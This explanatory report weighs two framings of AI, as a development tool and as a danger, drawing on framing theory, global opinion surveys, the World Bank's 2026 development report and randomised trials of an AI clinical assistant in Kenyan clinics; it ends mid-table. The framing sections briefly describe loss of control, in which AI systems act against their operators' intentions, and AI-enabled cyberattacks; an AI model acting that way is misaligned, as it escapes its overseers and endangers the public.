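# AI as a Development Tool and AI as a Danger: Two Framings and How Governments Weigh Them

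## Two ways of describing AI, and how to test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that learn patterns from data and use them to make predictions, write text or carry out tasks. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, governments have had to decide how much of this technology to encourage and how much to restrain. People who favour encouragement mostly describe AI as a development tool that could bring the knowledge of doctors, farm advisers and administrators to billions of people who have too few of them. A slogan for this view, "the greatest development tool of the 21st century", has no known author. People who favour restraint describe AI as a source of severe harm, possibly the gravest danger of the century.

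### What a framing is

Communication researchers call this kind of choice framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable to promote a particular reading of it. A full framing includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was American journalists during the Cold War, who treated foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

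To show how strong the effect can be, Entman described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the certain option. The psychologists also described the same programmes in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22% chose the certain option.

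The two framings of AI differ in a further way, because their users mostly pick out different facts. Here are the four parts for each:

| | Development framing | Danger framing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Billions of people have too few doctors, teachers, farm advisers and capable officials | AI could cause deaths or disruption on a scale that nobody can reverse |
| Cause | Training experts takes generations | AI grows more capable faster than people learn to control it, and some people will use it to do harm |
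| Moral judgement | Leaving a cheap source of expertise unused fails the people who need it most | Gambling with other people's lives for profit or advantage is reckless |
| Remedy | Spread AI tools, adapt them to local needs, and invest in electricity, internet access and skills | Test AI systems before release, restrict the dangerous ones, and slow down if safeguards lag |

The development column follows the World Bank's latest World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which makes the case for AI in low- and middle-income countries (those below the bank's high-income line, home to 6.8 billion people). The danger column condenses a range of warnings, the most severe being that AI could cause human extinction. The warnings cover both misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators'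 intentions in ways people can't readily stop.

According to Entman, what a speaker leaves out matters as much as what they include. The danger framing leaves out the patient who dies because the nearest doctor is a day's travel away, and the development framing leaves out the stolen password or home-made virus. Careful writers do mention the other side, and the World Bank lists fraud, cybercrime and biased decisions among AI's risks. But Entman distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a text and challenging its main frame. The World Bank treats the risks as reasons for a country to take up AI carefully, and still advises going ahead "with care but without delay".

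### An older pairing

On 19 October 2016, six years before ChatGPT, the physicist Stephen Hawking predicted that AI would be "either the best, or worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". He was speaking at the launch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The World Bank opens a chapter with the line and then disagrees with it, complaining that people who follow AI on social media also see only the extremes. The complaint is fair as a criticism of Hawking's wording, because "either, or" excludes the possibility that AI does a great deal of good in some places and severe harm in others.

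Governments have faced that sort of technology before. On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower gave the United Nations General Assembly a speech now known as "Atoms for Peace". He described how destructive nuclear arsenals had become, then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and supplying electricity to parts of the world that lacked it. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised help in using it, and the nuclear-armed members agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

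So a single bargain served both purposes, though imperfectly. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The bargain would be even harder to copy for AI. Inspectors can weigh and count uranium, but a trained AI model is a computer file, and the World Bank names several families of models that anyone can download and modify. Governments also ran the early nuclear programmes themselves, while private companies own most of the leading AI models.

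### Who leans which way

Survey evidence does not show a neat split between rich countries that fear AI and poor countries that welcome it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and of 5,023 more in the United States that June. Respondents were asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares across the 25 countries were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that the "equally both" group was the largest in 15 countries and that the mainly excited group was the largest in none.

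About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. At the low end, Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives 16% for South Korea and 19% for India. The World Bank, using the same data, notes that among low- and middle-income countries, concern was highest in Brazil and Argentina, at about the level of the United States and Europe, and lowest in Nigeria and India. It concludes that a country's circumstances matter as well as its income, which is consistent with South Korea's high income and low concern.

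Familiarity with AI may explain part of the pattern. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, so low concern in India could reflect inexperience. But within many countries, the people who have heard most about AI are more enthusiastic. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Enthusiasm also seems to go with trust in government. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. A single survey can't establish whether trust leads to enthusiasm or the reverse.

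Other polls find a similar geographic pattern. Ipsos, a market research company, surveys 32 countries about products and services that use AI. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons say such products make them nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and only 29% say they are excited. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited than most, and that Americans are the most likely to expect AI to make their economy worse. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, draws on several such surveys and finds that South-East Asians are consistently the most optimistic.

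All this is weaker evidence about the two framings than it looks. A person who worries about AI "in daily life" may be thinking of losing a call-centre job, a fake video of a politician or the end of the world, and the question does not distinguish between these worries.

News coverage gives a better idea of which harms people hear about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They managed to download 31,252 articles. They used GPT-4o, a large language model (an AI model trained on large amounts of text to understand and write language), to help pick out the articles that reported harmful effects of AI. That left 12,385 articles containing 36,793 harms, which the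 model sorted into seven categories from a standard catalogue of AI risks. To check the sorting, the researchers labelled 300 of the harms by hand. Measured against their labels, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The figures below are percentages of each country's harm-reporting articles. One article can count in several rows.

| Kind of harm | South Africa | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | India | Israel |
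|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 44.6 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Deliberate misuse | 32.5 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Misinformation | 18.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

Inequality, lost jobs and environmental damage led the coverage in South Africa and the United States, while misuse led it in the other four countries. The category closest to loss of control, which also includes ordinary unreliability, got less coverage, with its highest shares in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots that broke easily or lacked a moral compass, while right-leaning ones wrote about mass harm and extinction. On misuse, some right-leaning outlets wrote about governments using AI to push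 a left-wing agenda, and some left-leaning ones about AI spreading far-right material.

Allaham and colleagues looked only for harms, so their numbers can't be used to judge whether any country's press is hopeful about AI overall. They also left out articles that were paywalled or not in English, which is a serious gap for India. Nearly two-thirds of the harm-reporting articles (7,893) came from American outlets.

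### Three questions to keep apart

A nervous public could be wrong about AI, and so could a cheerful one. To judge either framing it helps to split it into three questions, which call for different kinds of evidence:

- Has anyone observed the benefit or the harm?
- How large could it become?
- What should a government do about it?

For example, the World Bank reports that AI tutoring programs have produced meaningful learning gains in several countries, and that there are early signs that students let AI do some of their thinking for them. Both claims are about what has already happened, so researchers can check them, ideally with a randomized controlled trial. These trials choose by chance which people or places receive a program, so that differences in the results can be credited to it.

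Any claim that a gain from a pilot would hold in every school in a country is a forecast. Pilots often have things that ordinary schools lack, such as reliable power and an enthusiastic project team. The World Bank concedes that it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth, creates better jobs or improves services at scale.

Even a firm forecast wouldn't settle what to do, because that also depends on what else the money could buy, who suffers when the software makes mistakes, and what people have now. An AI tutor much worse than a good teacher might still be worth buying for a village that has no teacher.

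The same split applies to danger. Some harms are already happening, such as fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people saying or doing things they never did. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of the size that the gravest warnings describe. That absence is weak reassurance when the systems change every few months, so the argument has to rest on forecasts, tests of what current models can do, and smaller incidents. Policy is a separate question here too. Someone may think a catastrophe unlikely and still support costly precautions because nobody could undo it, or think it likely and still oppose a particular law because it would burden harmless uses without restricting dangerous ones.

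Public argument often skips from one question to another. Enthusiasts conclude from a successful pilot that AI is a historic opportunity, and pessimists conclude from an alarming laboratory test that a ban is needed. Sceptics on both sides make the opposite mistake of assuming that what has not yet been observed will not happen.

### Both true, and still in competition

Both framings can be true at once, partly because they often concern different systems. A rain forecast sent to a farmer's phone can be useful while an AI agent running on a frontier model is dangerous. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and an AI agent uses software tools to carry out a series of steps toward a goal on its own.

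The harder cases are those in which the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. The World Bank points out that people with little or no programming skill can now build applications by describing what they want in everyday language. This helps a small clinic that could never afford a programmer, but also a fraudster who could never write malicious code, and a country may well see both effects in the same year. The World Bank expects cyberattacks to do the most damage where institutions are weak and computer systems are old.

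Governments still have to choose, because money, attention and rules are limited. A ministry with only a few people who understand AI can have them improve hospital software or test models for dangerous abilities, but probably can't do both well. Attention is even scarcer. Entman recalled that American debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered only two remedies, war soon or sanctions first. Negotiation was outside that frame, so it got little coverage and few supporters. Ministers can similarly overlook rural electricity when they meet about catastrophic risk, or safety testing when they meet about investment.

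The two framings conflict most over rules, because one rule often applies to both helpful and harmful uses. When companies release models for anyone to download, a start-up can adapt one to a local language without spending billions of dollars to build its own, which is the realistic option for most poorer countries. But anyone can also strip out the developer's safety limits, and no one can recall a copy afterwards. A government that restricts such releases makes misuse harder but also takes away the start-up's cheapest starting point. Companies are already deciding part of this themselves. By the World Bank's count, the open share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

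## The World Bank's case for AI as a development opportunity

The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, published on 4 August, is the fullest official statement of the development framing. Bank staff surveyed 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States for comparison. They also sent questionnaires to governments in 129 economies and got at least partial answers from 60.

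### How the argument works

The World Bank starts by calling AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The bank distinguishes AI from computers and factory robots by the kind of work it can do. An ordinary computer program follows rules written by a programmer. That works for payroll, but nobody can write out the rules for a farm adviser who has to identify a crop disease from a farmer's description and a blurry photo of a leaf, because advisers rely on experience that they often can't put into words. AI models learn patterns from large numbers of examples, so they can attempt this sort of judgement.

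The bank argues that these abilities, which it calls AI's "capabilities", matter most where skilled people are scarcest. In 2019, sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with a world average of 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in high-income countries. AI can stretch a small supply of experts by handling the hardest part of a job, so that people with less training can do the rest. For example, a nurse with the right software can screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a specialist. AI can also help trained people get more done, such as teachers planning lessons. One of the bank's examples is Nuru, a phone app that works offline and did better than agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves.

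Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI systems. The World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend more than $750 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Most of the leading firms are American or Chinese, so other countries may come to depend on technology they don't control and that suits someone else's needs. But this concentration also spares them the cost of building their own systems. The price of processing a million tokens (fragments of words) with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later.

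The last element is "complements", the bank's term for the electricity, internet access, skills, data and institutions without which AI tools do little good. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity, 68% have no consistent internet access, and 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Suitable data can be missing too. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the pictures that nurses took, because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training images.

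In an experiment in Kenya, small business owners got advice from an AI assistant on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while those doing badly got worse. According to the World Bank, weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business, whereas stronger ones kept asking until they got something useful. This counts against the theory that AI makes up for missing expertise, since the owners needed some expertise to benefit.

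### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The bank concludes from these elements that governments should first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later, if they can afford it, advance the technology by building frontier models of their own.

Adopting existing AI tools unchanged is cheap but often disappointing. In Nigeria, an AI tool for supporting medical decisions recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned what doctors do in rich countries. The World Bank therefore expects the largest gains to come from adapting AI to local needs. Developers can train a downloadable model further on local languages, connect it to local documents or shrink it to run on a phone. The bank calls the cheapest of these tools "small AI". Its favourite example is Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana used by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions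 a week over eight months produced nearly a year of extra learning, at about $5 per pupil.

Few countries will reach the stage of advancing AI. The bank mentions India's Sarvam AI, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models and InkubaLM, a model trained directly in five African languages. It advises most governments against pursuing "AI sovereignty", meaning control of every part of the supply chain, because a country with its own data centre would still need foreign chips. It would rather they buy from several countries and insist on systems that work together, so that they can replace a supplier without rebuilding everything.

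In the foreword, chief economist Indermit Gill favours predictive AI in back offices over chatbots that deal with the public as a way for governments to extend health, justice, education and farm advice. This is more conservative than his talk of expert knowledge arriving by text message would suggest. Predictive AI uses patterns in past data to forecast or classify. Kenya's courts, for instance, use it to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, and the Indian state of Telangana sends farmers AI weather forecasts.

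### Jobs, users and strategies

The World Bank is optimistic about work in developing countries because AI could automate a much smaller share of jobs there than in rich countries, but help with nearly as large a share. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. In announcing the report, the bank added that AI could make people meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, compared with 18.7% in rich ones. For every job at risk in poorer countries, AI could therefore help with 3.6 others, compared with only 1.3 in rich countries. This is why the foreword says developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear".

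These percentages come from an index that scores how well generative AI could do the tasks in each occupation. The World Bank treats high-scoring occupations as candidates for automation and middling ones as candidates for assistance. The method has some obvious weaknesses:

- The index builds on Polish descriptions of what each occupation involves, although a clerk in Malawi may spend the day quite differently from a clerk in Poland.
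- The results depend on where researchers draw the line. The bank counts about a quarter of occupations as exposed to AI, and it acknowledges that a lower threshold would give much higher shares.
- The scores describe what AI could do with today's tasks. They don't measure whether any employer uses it, or which new tasks it might create.

The foreword is also inconsistent with the rest of the report. It puts the share of rich-country jobs open to automation at more than a third. That is close to 32.9%, the sum of the two rich-country figures above, so the foreword's figure may include jobs that AI would help workers do as well as jobs it would replace.

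Actual use is far more unequal than potential use. Here are the World Bank's estimates of the share of internet users who had taken up ChatGPT by April 2025:

| Country group | Share of internet users |
|---|---|
| High-income | Nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% |
| Low-income | 0.7% |

In April 2025, an internet user in a rich country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although the share of jobs that AI could affect was only three times as high in rich countries. The true gap in use may be smaller, because the estimates count devices and connections instead of people, and people in rich countries tend to have more of both. The data also badly undercount China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure, and they may be out of date because AI use changes quickly.

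The surveys of firms are more encouraging. In Kenya and Nigeria, the share of formal firms with at least five employees that used AI rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% by 2025, roughly the American level. But much of this is light use, such as looking things up or drafting text. On average, 10% of firms in the six developing countries used AI agents or automated their workflows with AI, compared with 24% in the United States. Most workers in poorer countries aren't in such firms. Nearly 90% work in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves.

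By June 2026, more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. The World Bank concludes that the countries with the most to gain seem to be the least prepared. But a strategy is a weak measure of preparation, since a government can publish one without funding it, or prepare for AI without one by, for example, extending its power grid.

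### A century in a decade

The most prominent claim is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, though the wording varies. The World Bank's press release makes this conditional on governments acting swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Gill's foreword is narrower and refers to extending medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people. A heading on the World Bank's web page for the report omits both the "could" and the condition: "Be optimistic: AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century".

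The World Bank argues that training enough doctors, teachers and advisers takes generations, while software spreads quickly. Neither the report's foreword nor its overview calculates how long any of this would take with or without AI. There is good evidence that technology now spreads faster. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40, and computers and the internet took 20. ChatGPT got more than 70% of its traffic from the United States when it launched, but within six months half came from middle-income countries. However, the spread of chatbots to a country doesn't mean that sick people there get better. The World Bank itself notes that factories had to change their layouts before they got much out of electricity, and that offices needed years to reorganise around computers.

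To estimate how much AI could raise an economy's productivity, the World Bank uses a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu pioneered for AI. This method multiplies the productivity gain on the tasks AI affects by those tasks' share of the economy. If AI made people 15% more productive at tasks accounting for 4% of national output, for example, the whole economy would become 0.6% more productive. AI can therefore produce large gains in experiments but only small gains nationally. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US productivity by a total of only 0.66% over ten years. Economists who make more optimistic assumptions get larger estimates.

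The bank extended the method to 52 countries and found that advanced economies would gain more than twice as much productivity as developing ones, mostly because they use AI more. It then estimated potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain, for the 2020s. The last column below, calculated from the bank's rates, shows how many years at the original pace it would take to match ten years of growth at the faster one.

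| | Growth per year without AI gains | Growth per year, most optimistic case | Years of growth in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% | About 30 |
| Developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% | About 12 |

Even in the World Bank's most optimistic case, developing countries would get only about 12 years' worth of growth in a decade. Rich countries would come closer to the slogan. An extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year would still be valuable, making a developing economy about 8% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The bank stresses that these estimates are very uncertain and assume that countries keep using AI at current rates. They could be much too low if AI spreads faster.

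A defender of the slogan could fairly reply that growth is the wrong measure, since a cheap tool that catches tuberculosis early might save many lives while barely affecting national income. But there is little evidence on whether such tools work in ordinary clinics and schools. Reviewers working for the World Bank looked at 9,762 studies of AI in health. Only 57 tested tools for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and only 17 of those could show that AI caused a change in health, quality of care or efficiency. More than half of the government agencies that the bank surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income countries had no system for checking whether their AI worked.

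The World Bank cites productivity gains of 6% to 88% on individual tasks, such as 15% more output from customer support staff who used an AI assistant. But the 88% comes from a survey in which programmers judged their own productivity, and almost all the tasks are white-collar ones. The figures therefore provide little evidence about farming or market trading, which is the work many people in poorer countries do.

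The press release's urgency is also hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about which tools work, because governments that must buy within a narrow window have little time to test first. The World Bank tries to address both concerns by recommending contracts that pay suppliers for results and purchases that include continuous evaluation. That is sensible advice, but it requires skilled officials, whom these countries lack. In a model the bank built for Poland, countries that delay adoption lose gains they can't recover later. Poland is a high-income country with reliable electricity, so the result doesn't show how much a few years' delay would cost a country without a working grid.

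### Catching up or falling further behind

The same facts also support a gloomier reading, in which AI leaves poorer countries further behind. *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 United Nations Development Programme report on Asia and the Pacific, argues that countries come to AI with very unequal infrastructure, skills and institutions, so those already ahead will benefit first and most. The title alludes to the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. The report also argues that without deliberate policy, AI could undo decades of catching up by poorer countries.

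Gill's foreword uses the same history but takes the opposite tone. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, Britain was roughly four times as rich per person as India, and by the end of the twentieth century it was ten times as rich. He concludes that developing countries must not miss the AI revolution too.

The two institutions hardly disagree about what is likely to happen. The World Bank sees a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries. In the scenario it considers most likely, people adopt AI about as they adopted the internet, and use in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold by 2035. The gap in use with rich countries still widens from 24 to 46 percentage points, because use in rich countries starts higher and is also growing faster. Use in poorer countries would need to grow nearly twentyfold by 2035 to be on course to close the gap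 by 2055. The bank's optimism is therefore about how a country could do with AI compared with having no AI, and a government could accept that and still expect its country to become poorer relative to rich ones.

That distinction matters most to people who compete for jobs across borders. If AI makes a bank's customer service cheaper in Chicago, the bank may need fewer people in Manila, even if Filipino farmers and nurses benefit from AI at home.

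Money is the other constraint. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that many developing countries have high public debt and little room for costly AI industrial policies, such as subsidies to create a domestic AI industry. Governments often don't properly measure the cost of these policies. The institute sees adopting AI as the affordable option, through better governance and conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

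The World Bank advises adapting AI models that others have built. It also warns that badly designed subsidies could leave taxpayers with most of the risk while a few politically connected firms take most of the reward. Uzbekistan is one country that uses subsidies, offering tax exemptions and cheap electricity to attract data centres.

But debt is a problem for the World Bank's own programme too. The foreword says that AI's benefits cost little, which may be true of a tutoring service at $5 a pupil, but wiring a third of Africa's rural schools and teaching children to read are expensive. A finance minister could reasonably answer that the expensive parts of an AI strategy were already priorities before AI. The bank more or less agrees, saying that the "analog" foundations arguably matter more than the digital ones. It is working with partners to provide electricity to 300 million people in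 sub-Saharan Africa by 2030.

### The risks the bank accepts

The World Bank takes the threat to office work seriously because these jobs matter more than their number suggests. In Kenya, computing, professional services and finance provided 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. The Philippines employs about 1.3 million people in call centres and other outsourced services.

Evidence of job losses so far is mixed. Across low- and middle-income countries, the release of ChatGPT had no statistically clear effect on job advertisements. In South Asia, though, advertisements fell by about 20% for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace. One large freelance platform reported that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. The World Bank also cites some research that found no effect on outsourcing and some suggesting that AI could increase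 it by making foreign workers more productive.

Weak institutions make other harms worse. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals locked the computer systems of several ministries and demanded a ransom, and AI has since made such attacks easier. In 2025, Africa had 66 active fact-checking organisations for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for half as many people. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance tools after political unrest. Bias can cause less visible harm, as in Bangladesh, where a system based on phone records was worse than traditional methods at identifying poor households.

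The World Bank advises governments to begin with voluntary industry standards and to apply existing laws where the standards fall short. Standards are guidelines, usually written by technical experts, on matters such as testing, auditing and managing risk. Organisations have published or are developing more than 800 for AI. The case for starting with standards is that experts can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a law, and that many poorer countries already have modern privacy and consumer laws they can't afford to enforce.

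Existing laws can do a fair amount to regulate AI. Senegal's data protection authority stopped an employer from monitoring staff with facial recognition. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that AI can't replace a judge's own judgement. The Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit images until it had stronger safeguards. The World Bank concedes that companies may neglect harms to society when safety conflicts with profit. It also concedes that developing countries have little say in writing the standards they're supposed to start with.

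### "Hype", "hysteria" and the most severe risks

The bank wants developing countries to be "blinded neither by the hype nor the hysteria". It uses "hype" mainly for the race to build the most advanced AI and "hysteria" mainly for the fear of mass unemployment. The foreword says developing countries should let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity" and ask instead whether they will arrive late to another technological revolution.

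There is a decent argument for the World Bank's focus on development. A ministry in Malawi can't test a frontier model or stop a Californian company from training one, and officials who spend time on extinction risk have less time to fix clinics.

The World Bank's advice doesn't account for the threat that dangerous AI poses to countries that can't build it. A computer virus or a disease made with the help of AI wouldn't stop at the borders of the country that built the model, and an epidemic would kill more people where hospitals are weak. In a footnote about Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released only to a restricted group, the Bank warns that criminals could use abilities like Mythos's to attack computer systems faster than large organisations can prepare their defences. This comes close to acknowledging the wider danger, but the Bank doesn't change its main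 advice as a result.

The report's overview lists safety testing as a subject for voluntary standards. It suggests new laws on training-data transparency, uses that are especially harmful, surveillance without consent, and government purchases of high-risk systems. These laws would all govern how people use AI inside a country, and none would restrict a model whose release alone puts other countries at risk. Voluntary standards are a poor fit for that case because the company that releases the model gets the revenue while other people bear most of the danger. Existing laws also tend to apply after the harm is done, which is tolerable for a biased loan decision but much less so for an epidemic.

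Low-income countries could do little about such models alone, but they could press for binding international rules, access to safety test results, or help defending their computer systems. The bank urges them to take part in talks such as the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and notes that initiatives outside the UN systematically underrepresent them. If they follow the foreword and leave catastrophic risk to others, they will have less to ask for in those talks.

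## Healthcare: an AI assistant tested in Kenyan clinics

Health care is a good test of the World Bank's argument about scarce experts because researchers can check whether patients get better. Some of the first tests of a large language model on real patients took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. These officers treat everything from colds to chest pain, often with no specialist to ask.

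### How AI Consult works

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, runs inside the software that clinical officers use to keep medical records. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important box, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

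- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinical officer decides what to do, even after a red alert. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard an abnormal sound and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

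*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the extensive work needed to make the tool usable. An earlier version gave advice only when someone clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The new version at first raised so many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the rule, since people who see too many alerts stop reading them. The advice also had to come quickly, because it is awkward for an officer to change the plan after explaining it to a patient.

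### Fewer mistakes in the notes

Korom and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI published the first study in July 2025. Penda had given a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from late January to mid-April. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. The main comparison began in March, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

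OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to review a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

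Those are relative reductions. The published figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. The tool helped, but about half of visits with it still contained a treatment error by the reviewers' standard.

OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis. Random allocation and blinded reviewers limit how much its involvement could have distorted the result. The reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement tends to hide real differences between groups, so it can't easily explain the one the study found.

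A more serious problem is that the reviewers saw only what clinicians had typed. AI Consult pushes clinicians to type more, and by the end their notes averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote down the answer would look like a better clinician. History-taking errors fell the most, which fits this explanation. But the clinicians may really have been more thorough, since a typical visit took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without.

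The tool did little until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with other people's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them, it stayed at about 40%. A health ministry that bought the software without the coaching might get a result closer to the first month's.

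Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those treated by clinicians with the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

### What happened to patients

The follow-up trial was designed to settle the question about patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

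The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

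Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen by officers with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen by officers without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at the Pipeline clinic 90 and 585 did. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but it means that Michigan Public's "23% decrease in treatment failures" is a statistical estimate, not a drop in the raw counts.

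The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from an odds ratio of 0.55 to 1.08. When failures are this rare, odds are nearly the same as risks, so the tool could have prevented almost half of all failures or caused 8% more. The result isn't statistically significant because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

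Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect per 1,000 patients, using a related statistical model that gave a somewhat wider range. The last column below applies their figures to Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, assuming those visits resemble the trial's.

| | Failures per 1,000 patients | Failures per year at Penda |
|---|---|---|
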